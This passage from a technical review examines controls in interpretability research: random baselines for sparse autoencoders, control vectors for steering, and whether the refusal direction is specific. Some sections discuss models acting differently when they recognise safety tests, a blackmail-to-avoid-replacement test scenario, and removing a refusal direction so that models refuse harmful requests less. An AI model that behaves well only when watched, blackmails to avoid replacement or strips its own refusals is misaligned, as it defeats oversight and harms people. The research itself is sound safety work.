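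The AUROC scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The method can still give low scores, however, as it did when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding and the scores fell close to chance. The trained versions of the smaller models also scored higher than the random ones.

The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

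H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to the token "gas" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract. In random models, it stayed low, because many features responded to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe, which helps to explain why they score well.

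*SAEBench* (2025) offers a partial reply by comparing SAEs for the trained and random versions of Pythia-1B on several tests. The SAEs for the trained model were only slightly better on automated descriptions, but much better at classifying concepts with a few features and at removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. The SAEs for the random model scored higher on a test of whether ablating a concept's features leaves other concepts unaffected. A probe on the models' full activations also classified concepts better on the trained model (94% against 84%), so the SAEs may account for only part of the improvement in classification.

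A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted Heap and colleagues' results but attributed them partly to how the descriptions were generated and scored. Heap and colleagues themselves claim only that high average scores don't show that an SAE has found learned computations, not that SAEs find none.

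### Random dictionaries

A random network tests whether the model needed to learn anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and tested whether the SAE needed to learn anything. An SAE has two parts. The encoder decides how active each feature is on a given input, and the decoder contains the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions:

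- In the *frozen decoder*, the directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random, and the SAE learns only thresholds and directions.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

They compared these on the 73,728-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The interpretability test measured how accurately a language model could use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it. The best restricted version scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. On sparse probing, which measures how well the single best feature classifies a concept such as sentiment, the restricted version scored 0.69 and the ordinary one 0.72. In the causal editing test, a successful edit might make the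 model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The restricted version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

Those figures take the best restricted version for each test. Results for one type of SAE show that no single version matched the ordinary SAE on everything:

| | Ordinary | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
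| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The differences are also less negligible than they look. Across all the models and layers tested, the ordinary SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three training runs of each kind.

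The soft-frozen decoder is a weaker null than its name suggests, because every feature in it could still move a long way towards a real concept. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn in both decoder versions, and it controls when a feature is active, which the interpretability and probing tests depend on.

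The frozen encoder is a better test of those two scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5.

Still, 0.64 on sparse probing is well above chance for features with random activation patterns. Much of this is due to the number of features, because the test picks the best one for each concept. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to a given concept will have a cosine of about 0.09 to it, several times the typical value. Tightening the soft-frozen limit from 0.8 to 0.95 also lowered the scores only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64 for probing and from 0.73 to 0.68 for editing. So Korznikov and colleagues are right that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned the model's features.

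Near-equal scores can also mean that a test isn't working. Causal editing averages two scores, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary SAE scored 0.51 and the restricted ones 0.49 to 0.51. The ordinary SAE barely passed the positive control, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about random features.

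Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common, so the task was possible in principle.

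In this simulation the features occur independently, which is unlikely in a real model. But if the bias towards common features carries over to real models, an SAE could easily miss a concept as rare in ordinary text as a model's own deception. The researcher would then find only features that overlap with it, such as one for alarming text.

### What near-equal averages mean for one feature

An average over 200 features can't show that any particular feature is spurious. Trained and random SAEs could have the same average even if the trained one contained a few excellent features that the random one lacked.

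To test a single feature, the researcher has to repeat the whole search that found it. If the claimed deception feature was the best of 73,728, the researcher should compare it with the best feature in a random dictionary of the same size, not a typical one. Repeating the search in 20 random dictionaries gives an empirical p-value that can be no smaller than 1/21. Korznikov and colleagues report 12 hours of computing per SAE, so this would take ten days on one graphics processor.

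If the best random features do just as well, the researcher can no longer argue that the SAE discovered a deception feature. The feature may still be useful for monitoring if it accurately classifies new texts, including calm lies and alarming honest messages.

If the claimed feature clearly outperforms the random ones, training probably produced it. The feature may still not be specific, because models also learn to represent alarm. Shi and colleagues note that a good description of a feature doesn't show that the model uses it.

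### Several explanations can pass the same test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting false positives "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations can all do better than chance and fit the data equally well. Its simplest example is a network with one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

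A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and might report that A is responsible. Another who switches off A could report the same of B. Both findings would easily beat a null based on random networks, and more data wouldn't decide between them. Choosing the simpler explanation wouldn't work either, because the two are equally simple.

Setting each unit directly distinguishes these explanations. If X is 0 and the researcher sets only A to 1, the output becomes 1, which is impossible if only B matters. Setting only B to 1 also makes the output 1, which rules out the explanation that only A matters. Either unit can therefore produce the output on its own.

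The example is easy because the researcher knows there are two pathways and where they are. In a large network, some backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

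## Does steering with a direction show that the direction is specific?

Unlike recordings, steering can show that a direction affects what a model does. But adding any large vector can disturb a model, so researchers need controls that separate the effect of what the direction represents from the effect of the disturbance.

### Silencing an area that a skill doesn't need

Otchy and colleagues found the same problem in animals (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015). They briefly silenced the motor cortex of rats trained to make a precise pattern of movements, and an area called Nif in songbirds that had learned a song. Both skills deteriorated badly, which would normally suggest that these areas produce them. But when they permanently destroyed the same areas, both skills recovered on their own, so the areas can't be essential.

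In the birds, the researchers traced the discrepancy to HVC, a song-control area that receives signals from Nif. The sudden loss of those signals disrupted HVC's own function. In the days after a permanent lesion, HVC and the song both recovered.

A language model can't recover in this way, because its weights stay fixed while it runs. Steering and ablation therefore resemble the brief silencing. They send unusual activations to the later layers, which may impair anything those layers do, including functions unrelated to the direction.

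### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used double dissociation to separate specific effects from general damage. Two interventions are doubly dissociated if each changes one behaviour and leaves the other's behaviour alone. For two directions, v₁ and v₂, an invented example might look like this:

| | Change in flattery | Change in use of French |
|---|---|---|
| Add v₁ (flattery direction) | +40 points | +3 points |
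| Add v₂ (French direction) | +4 points | +50 points |

The first row alone would be weak evidence, because flattery might simply be easier to disturb than French. The two rows together rule out this explanation. Suppose each effect were just the size of the disturbance multiplied by the fragility of the behaviour. Then v₁ would have to be the larger disturbance, because it has the larger effect on flattery. But v₂ has the larger effect on French, so it would also have to be the larger disturbance, which is a contradiction.

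The argument assumes that a larger disturbance always has a larger effect, which isn't guaranteed. It also can't rule out that the direction represents a broader concept, since a direction for general agreeableness would give the same first row as one for flattery.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used a design close to this one in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four models with the same vectors at the same strength while the models either answered questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks. The vectors that changed the models' answers were largely separate from those that changed their actions, which is hard to explain by general disturbance.

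*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) tested a much less specific vector, which was built to make a model act as if it were in ordinary use. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, the vector reduced the share of answers that mentioned being tested from 14.0% to 11.0%, as intended. It also had the unintended effect of reducing the refusal rate from 31.0% to 23.1%, a slightly larger drop in relative terms.

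Lower evaluation awareness could itself reduce refusals, if the model refuses partly because it suspects a test. But changing selected neurons instead of steering with the vector reduced mentions of testing far more at a similar refusal rate. This suggests that much of the drop in refusals came from something else in the vector.

### Random vectors of the same length

Researchers usually can't test every other behaviour, so they compare the vector with control vectors. The most common control is a random vector of the same length. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested Contrastive Activation Addition against this control and two harder ones, on seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The behaviours included sycophancy, refusal and resistance to being shut down.

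For each behaviour, Raj chose the strength that changed the model's answers most without lowering any of three benchmark scores by more than a set amount. This produced 109 distinct settings. Raj then tested each on new questions and compared it with 20 control vectors of each type. The real vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points.

| Control | Average shift | Settings in which the real vector beat the control |
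|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.1 points | 105 of 109 |
| Real examples, shuffled labels | 0.1 points | 79 of 109 |
| Random, same disruption of unrelated text | 0.3 points | 92 of 109 |

A vector counted as beating the control if it exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the 20 control results, and therefore at least 19 of them. Between five and ten of the 109 settings would pass by chance, and all three results are far above that.

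The average shifts from random vectors are tiny, but the individual shifts could still be large, because a random vector is as likely to push the model one way as the other and the pushes could cancel out in the average. The last column takes the spread of these shifts into account, and by that measure the real vectors fail the comparison with shuffled labels in more than a quarter of settings.

Beating a random vector is also an easy test, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared 320 random directions for Qwen3-14B with a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, and the cosine similarities had a standard deviation of 0.014. Beating random vectors therefore shows that a steering vector works better than unrelated directions, but not that it works better than a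 somewhat similar direction with a different meaning.

### Shuffled labels

A shuffled vector uses the same examples as the real one. If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, the researcher tosses a coin for each pair and reverses the difference if it lands heads:

v = (±d₁ ± d₂ ± … ± dₙ) ÷ n

The researcher then rescales the result to the length of the real vector. This control keeps the same topics, format and method, and is meant to remove only the consistent difference between positive and negative examples.

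Luo and colleagues found that shuffling often fails to remove that difference. In the extreme case where every pair gave exactly the same difference d, the shuffled average would be a positive or negative multiple of d, and rescaling would turn it into either the real vector or its exact opposite. About half of the control vectors would therefore be identical to the real vector.

Real pairs differ from one another, so the copying is only partial. Its extent depends on how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the average difference:

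A = (typical size of the part of dᵢ along the average) ÷ (typical length of dᵢ)

The cosine similarity between shuffled and real vectors has a standard deviation of roughly A. For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Using more pairs doesn't reduce this spread, because it shrinks the shuffled average as a whole and rescaling undoes the shrinking.

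A real vector can therefore fail this test because some controls are nearly the same vector. If Raj's shuffled vectors behaved like these, about five in each set of 20 would have had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. That could explain many of the 30 failures, although Raj didn't report the cosines. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines, which take very little computation.

### Equal disruption

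Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers are sensitive to some directions and nearly indifferent to others. Raj and Luo and colleagues therefore also matched vectors by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(token) × ln[p(token) ÷ q(token)]

Here p is the probability the model gives each possible next token without steering, and q is the probability with steering. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and steering changes these to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is about 0.02.

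For small vectors, the divergence grows with the square of the vector's length. So if a random vector causes only a hundredth as much disruption as a real one of the same length, it has to be ten times longer to cause the same disruption. This may be why Raj's vectors beat the random ones in 105 settings at equal length but in only 92 at equal disruption.

Luo and colleagues compared their sycophancy vector with three families of 320 directions at matched disruption. The vector had a larger effect than every ordinary random direction and every random mixture of the eight directions along which the model's activations varied most. In the third family, four shuffled vectors had larger effects than the real one, so p = 0.016, just above the required threshold of 0.01. All four had cosines above 0.8 with the real vector.

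The vector also failed a stricter requirement concerning the questions on which steering worked worst, but the researchers don't know how often a good vector would fail it. Vectors can pass the full set of tests, as those for continuing an English text in French did in two models.

Across all 960 directions, the effect depended strongly on similarity to the tested vector:

| Average cosine with the tested vector | Average effect, as a share of the tested vector's |
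|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

In the middle rows of the table, directions with a cosine of 0.30 to the tested vector (73 degrees away) had nearly three-quarters of its effect. A steering result therefore can't identify which of many directions represents the concept. The table pools three families of directions that also differ in other ways, and it covers one behaviour in one layer of one model.

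Unrelated directions also had 29% of the effect. If random directions raised and lowered sycophancy equally, their average effect would be close to zero. Disturbing this model in almost any way seems to make it somewhat less sycophantic on this measure.

### Unrelated vectors with a meaning of their own

None of these controls tests whether a *meaningful* vector about something else would have worked just as well. Shih, Winnicki and Darve tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) with "function vectors", which researchers build from the outputs of a few attention heads while a model performs a task.

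They gave each model ten worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled between them, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then added a vector built from correct examples and measured how far it shifted the model towards the right answer. A score of 1 matches the improvement from replacing the activations at the final token, in every remaining layer, with those from a correct prompt. All the vectors for a given model had the same length:

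| Vector | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Another task's | −0.03 | 0.67 |
| Natural change for that prompt | −0.10 | 0.61 |
| Average natural change | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Random | −0.32 | 0.18 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked. In Qwen, the vector for another task worked at least as well, so the effect wasn't specific to changing tense. The two "natural change" rows are weaker evidence that Qwen's vector isn't specific, because they come from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so we might expect them to help.

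One possible explanation is that Qwen's vectors reduce the influence of the misleading examples, which would improve performance on any task the model could already infer from the rest of the prompt. Shih and colleagues tested only one task per model in this comparison, so the contrast could also be due to the tasks rather than the models.

A researcher who had compared Qwen's vector only with the random one would have found a threefold difference and might have called Qwen's vector specific. Random and meaningful vectors give different results because a random vector spreads its length across all dimensions. Suppose a layer has 5,000 dimensions and later layers respond to only 50 of them. A random vector of length 10 then has a length of only about 1 within those 50 dimensions, while a vector of the same length built from real activations might have nearly all of its length there.

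Even when a random vector is scaled to disrupt the model as much as the steering vector does, it still changes many things slightly rather than a few things a lot. It therefore tests whether the size of a change is enough to explain an effect. Steering with a meaningful but unrelated vector tests whether any change that later layers can use would produce the same effect.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

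Anthropic has used steering to test whether its Claude models behave well in safety tests only because they recognise the tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SAE features related to evaluation and with vectors from contrasting sentences, such as ones that introduced a scenario as fictional or as real. This made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested. According to a summary of *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, one vector left the rate of misaligned behaviour unchanged and another raised it to 8%.

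The researchers later used random controls too. A contributor to the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage, apparently from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports that suppressing a vector that contrasted testing with conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Other evaluation vectors and the random controls had much less effect. Since this vector had the largest effect of several, the fair comparison is with the largest effect among an equal number of random controls, for the same reason that the best SAE feature should be compared with the best random one.

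In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team tried the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model. They used a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Their controls included a vector made from two sentences, one about placing a book on the top shelf and one about placing it on the bottom shelf.

According to Smith in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, the shelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector about evaluation did. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail. Steering towards the top shelf prevented it, and the model often wrote that it was being evaluated.

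General damage would not normally have opposite effects when the steering is reversed, and the team also monitored mathematics and tool-use scores to check that steering didn't badly damage the model. So the shelf vector affected something fairly specific, though nobody would have guessed what from the two sentences. "Top shelf" and "bottom shelf" also mean high and low quality, so the vector may have contained a general contrast between good and bad.

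This result weakens the inference from steering to evaluation awareness, because a change in blackmail no longer shows that the model's beliefs about being tested caused it. The team still thinks that evaluation awareness probably did change behaviour in Anthropic's experiments. One way to test this would be to build a hundred vectors from unrelated sentence pairs and see whether the evaluation vectors stand out from them.

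There is also evidence that such steering can work as intended. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made the model act as if it were deployed, even during evaluation. Because the researchers knew in advance how the model behaved in deployment, they could check that steering produced that behaviour rather than just a different one.

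### Changing the dose and the sign

A dose-response curve shows how behaviour changes as the steering strength increases. If a direction has a specific effect, that effect should normally grow steadily from low strengths and reverse when the researcher subtracts the direction instead of adding it. On GLM-5, some effects rose and fell as the strength increased, so a result at one strength is hard to interpret.

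Adding and subtracting a vector lets researchers split its effect in the same way that neuroscientists separate value from salience by comparing reward with punishment:

directional part = (result when adding − result when subtracting) ÷ 2

shared part = (result when adding + result when subtracting) ÷ 2 − result without steering

General disturbance contributes mostly to the shared part. Raj had a language model rate free-form answers from 0 to 4 for three behaviours, and the formulas give very different results for them:

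| Behaviour | Subtracting | No steering | Adding | Directional part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | +0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | +0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

The sycophancy vector clearly has a directional effect. The hallucination vector increased hallucination equally whether it was added or subtracted, as expected if steering merely made the model less reliable. Yet the same kind of vector had worked on multiple-choice questions. The split between directional effects and effects shared by adding and subtracting is approximate, because Raj chose the strengths for each separately, and steering more strongly on one side would also produce a shared effect.

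By the same calculation, the effect of Luo and colleagues' vector is almost entirely directional. Adding the vector raised the sycophancy score by 4.23 and subtracting it lowered the score by 3.90, so the shared part is only 0.17.

The length of a steering vector matters too. Shih and colleagues used vectors 77 times as long as the natural difference in activation between a correct and a shuffled prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When shortened to the natural length, the vectors had almost no effect (0.007 and 0.017). Putting the model's own activation from the correct prompt into the same layer also had almost no effect. The vectors therefore don't seem to work by restoring the state that the model normally reaches at that point, even in Llama, where their effect was specific.

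Researchers also need to check that the steered model still writes sensibly. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that none of 1,120 outputs was empty or repetitive, even with vectors one and a half times as long as the activations, and that the typical length of the outputs hardly changed. The researchers who tested evaluation awareness on AgentHarm found that steering all 64 layers of their model produced incoherent text, so they steered only some layers.

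Steering can cause subtler damage even when the model's text remains coherent. Raj's vectors had stayed within limits set on three benchmarks, but with the middle limit, three percentage points, they still lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by an average of 10 points. Steering can also weaken a model's safety behaviour when the direction has no obvious connection with safety, as *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* illustrates.

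### Predicting more than one outcome

The most convincing interventions are predicted to have different effects in different circumstances. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each move. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers then changed the model's internal representation of that bit without changing the written text.

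If the edit changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so on 80% of trials in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, whereas a vector that simply made one answer more likely would have done so whatever the move was.

This test requires a rule for what should happen next, and nobody has such a rule for sycophancy or deception. But researchers can predict when a direction should *not* change the answer. Luo and colleagues did this with vectors meant to make models stick to the truth. Such a vector should make a model disagree with users only when they are wrong.

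They tested 64 facts in two models, with two ways of scoring the answers. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the vectors made the models more accurate when the user was wrong. In three of the four, they also made the models less accurate when the user was right. Those vectors seem to have made the models more likely to disagree with the user rather than more truthful, which a test using only mistaken users would have missed.

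In free-form answers, by contrast, the vector for one of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, raised the share that human raters judged correct by 17 percentage points when users were wrong and did not lower it when users were right. The vector for Qwen3-14B had almost no effect in either case. The DeepSeek vector appears to make the model contrary by one measure but truthful by another, so even a well-chosen pair of predictions needs testing on the kind of output that matters in practice.

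## Is the refusal direction specific to refusal?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single direction controls whether a chatbot refuses a request. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each formatting token between the request and the reply. Of the resulting vectors, they kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of prompts. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it made them refuse harmful ones less often.

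One of the harmless instructions was to list three physical benefits of yoga. With the refusal direction added, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". A direction that represents danger would produce that answer, but so could anything else that makes the model refuse, because refusals commonly cite danger. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

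There are at least four things it could represent, and they lead to different predictions:

| What the direction represents | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Perceived harm | With the direction added, the model also judges harmless requests to be harmful |
| The decision to refuse | The model refuses, but its judgement of harm stays the same |
| The wording of a refusal | The reply opens like a refusal but may go on to answer |
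| A wider reluctance to answer | The direction also responds to questions that are ambiguous or that the model can't answer |

The original contrast can't separate harm from refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. As with benchmark questions and casual messages earlier, the difference is the sum of two main effects, here those of harm and refusal. Separating them requires the two rarer combinations, harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The scoring also doesn't separate the decision to refuse from the wording of the reply, since it counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal.

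### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for harm and refusal separately. Steering along their harmfulness direction could make models interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgement of harm. This is good evidence against the first row of the table, though a model's judgement is hard to measure during steering. In a forum thread with the same title as the paper, one of the researchers acknowledged that a steered model may ignore the question meant to reveal its judgement and decline to answer.

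*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar separation in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Readings along a harm direction, taken at the end of the request, differed by about five standard deviations between harmful and harmless requests, but this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal direction.

Readings along two nearly perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together if inputs with one property usually have the other. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports this pattern. On test requests that the model refused, refusal readings averaged 6.3 to 8.3 standard deviations above the mean for 10,000 benign prompts. On requests that it answered, they still averaged 2.5 to 3.1 standard deviations above that mean. In one set of requests, 94% of the refused ones and 27% of the answered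 ones exceeded a threshold that only 1% of the benign prompts passed.

The refusal reading therefore tracks fairly well whether the model refuses, but it also responds to something in requests that the model answers. That something is most likely harmfulness, because the researchers built this refusal direction by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues had.

### The wording of a refusal

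The content of a refusal direction also depends on the layer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the direction in Gemma-2-9B into components and looked up the SAE features closest to each one. For one component, the leading features at layer 9 were about step-by-step guides, do-it-yourself projects and chemical reactions. At layer 31 they were about apologies, regret and safety warnings. The layer 9 features describe content that is typical of harmful requests but also appears in many harmless ones, while the layer 31 features describe the language of the reply.

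Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested the wording explanation on a different kind of refusal, in which a model's output states that it lacks the answer. Qwen3-1.7B usually begins these refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei trained a probe to distinguish them from confident wrong answers, and the ten words whose likelihood the probe's direction increased most were all versions of "as".

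Kazei then added this direction on 30 questions that the model would otherwise have answered wrongly, using a vector about 0.9 times as long as the activation. Replies that opened like a refusal rose from 3 to 29, but only 9 of the 30 were refusals when read in full. The others began "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the reply to begin with "As", without changing the activations, produced 11 refusals. So the direction seems to control the opening of the reply rather than the decision to refuse.

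That conclusion depends heavily on where Kazei intervened. Kazei added the vector after Qwen's last layer, at the last token of the prompt, where only the first token of the reply remains to be computed. A vector added there can affect the reply only through that token, so the experiment would have missed any direction for the decision itself in earlier layers. In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei intervened at layer 19, with several layers remaining, and vectors at most as long as the activation turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals.

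The same experiments show that a difference of means can capture the topic of the prompts as well as refusal. Qwen's refusals all concerned recent events, and the difference of means for them also favoured words such as "current" and "present". Its cosine with the probe's direction was only 0.46.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Six sets concerned safety or policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two contained requests for things the model can't do, including ones that treat it as human. Two contained incomplete or unanswerable requests, and the last contained harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

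In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the other directions. Joad and colleagues correctly concluded that the kinds of refusal are geometrically distinct, though readers could easily take a cosine of 0.5 as evidence that they are also half alike.

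Ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting the average for the same pool of harmless prompts. The averages for two kinds of refused request and for the harmless prompts form a triangle, and the angle between the two directions is the angle at the harmless corner. If all three averages are equally far apart, that angle is 60 degrees and its cosine is 0.5. The typical cosine is therefore what one would get if two kinds of refused request were no more like each other than like the harmless prompts.

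Steering provides better evidence that the directions share something. Joad and colleagues tested all 11 on the same 200 prompts, chosen so that each model originally refused half of those it should refuse and half of the harmless ones. These are the results for three of the directions, with refusals of prompts the model should refuse first and refusals of harmless prompts second:

| Direction built from | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
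|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100%, 97% | 88%, 85% | 96%, 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92%, 94% | 65%, 70% | 50%, 47% |

Every direction made every model refuse more, whether or not refusal was appropriate, except the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which did almost nothing. The directions are bound to look alike when refusal rates are near 100%, but the researchers found broadly the same trade-off with weaker steering.

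The trade-off is unsurprising, because adding a fixed vector raises the reading by the same amount for every prompt and so can't make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The more informative result is that a direction built from harmless requests, such as those that treat the model as human, increased refusals across a test set that included harmful requests, which is hard to explain if the direction represents only harm.

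The directions differed more in the replies they produced. Those from requests that treat the model as human gave replies stressing that it isn't human, those from incomplete requests gave short expressions of confusion, and those from safety datasets gave warnings about harm or illegality.

Joad and colleagues explain this with SAE features. For each set, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on correctly refused prompts than on correctly answered harmless ones. A small group of features ranked highly across many sets, and a larger group did so in only one or a few. Steering with ten top features reproduced the rise in refusals, while ten random features had much weaker and less consistent effects.

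The core may still not be specific to refusal. The ranking uses the same two combinations as Arditi and colleagues' contrast, so a feature that responds to harm would rank highly even if it had nothing to do with the decision to refuse. The researchers could check this with the other two combinations, which are in their test set. Some of the shared features also received labels about harm in one dataset and about the model's capabilities in another, as one would expect if they respond to something broader than either.

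### Lack of knowledge, ambiguity and harm

A fairer comparison gives each kind of refusal its own matched control. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and format within each set. For example, one prompt might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, which a model should refuse for lack of knowledge. A second might ask for a real person's private number, which it should refuse for safety. The other two are close variants that it should answer. They kept only sets on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended.

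Each of the two directions is a refusal minus its own control, so the triangle argument doesn't apply. At the layer where the directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in every model, which is strong evidence that they share a component.

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the shared direction, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a type-specific remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. These figures add no new evidence, because they follow from the cosine. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of c, then

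shared part = √((1 + c) ÷ 2)

type-specific part = √((1 − c) ÷ 2)

A cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92 and 0.39. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a "shared" part of 0.71.

Probes offer a more independent check. A probe trained on safety refusals separated knowledge refusals from their controls with 81% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. A simpler possibility is that the knowledge probe learned to recognise made-up names, which the safety prompts don't contain.

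The type-specific parts became distinct only in the last few layers. In those layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the contrast between the two types separated words like "illegal" and "privacy" from words like "presently". Adding the type-specific parts changed the reason the model gave for refusing. In the researchers' example, the knowledge part shifted the reason towards a lack of information, and the safety part shifted it towards a concern about harm. They propose that a model first commits to refusing and then settles on a reason.

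Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions to the comparison. They built each direction from 64 pairs of prompts that share a template. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous until one adds the year 2006. In other pairs, they replaced a real novel with an invented one, or a harmful task with an ordinary one. They tested the directions mainly on Qwen3-4B, with 128 new pairs of each kind.

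Steering along the missing-knowledge or harm direction changed how often the model declined to answer questions of all three kinds (ambiguous, missing-knowledge and harmful), while steering along the ambiguity direction changed this only for ambiguous and missing-knowledge questions. With the ambiguity direction added, the model generated reasoning that a question about a bill could refer to several bills, followed by a request to specify which one. A direction that controlled only the wording of a refusal would be unlikely to have this effect, though this is a single example.

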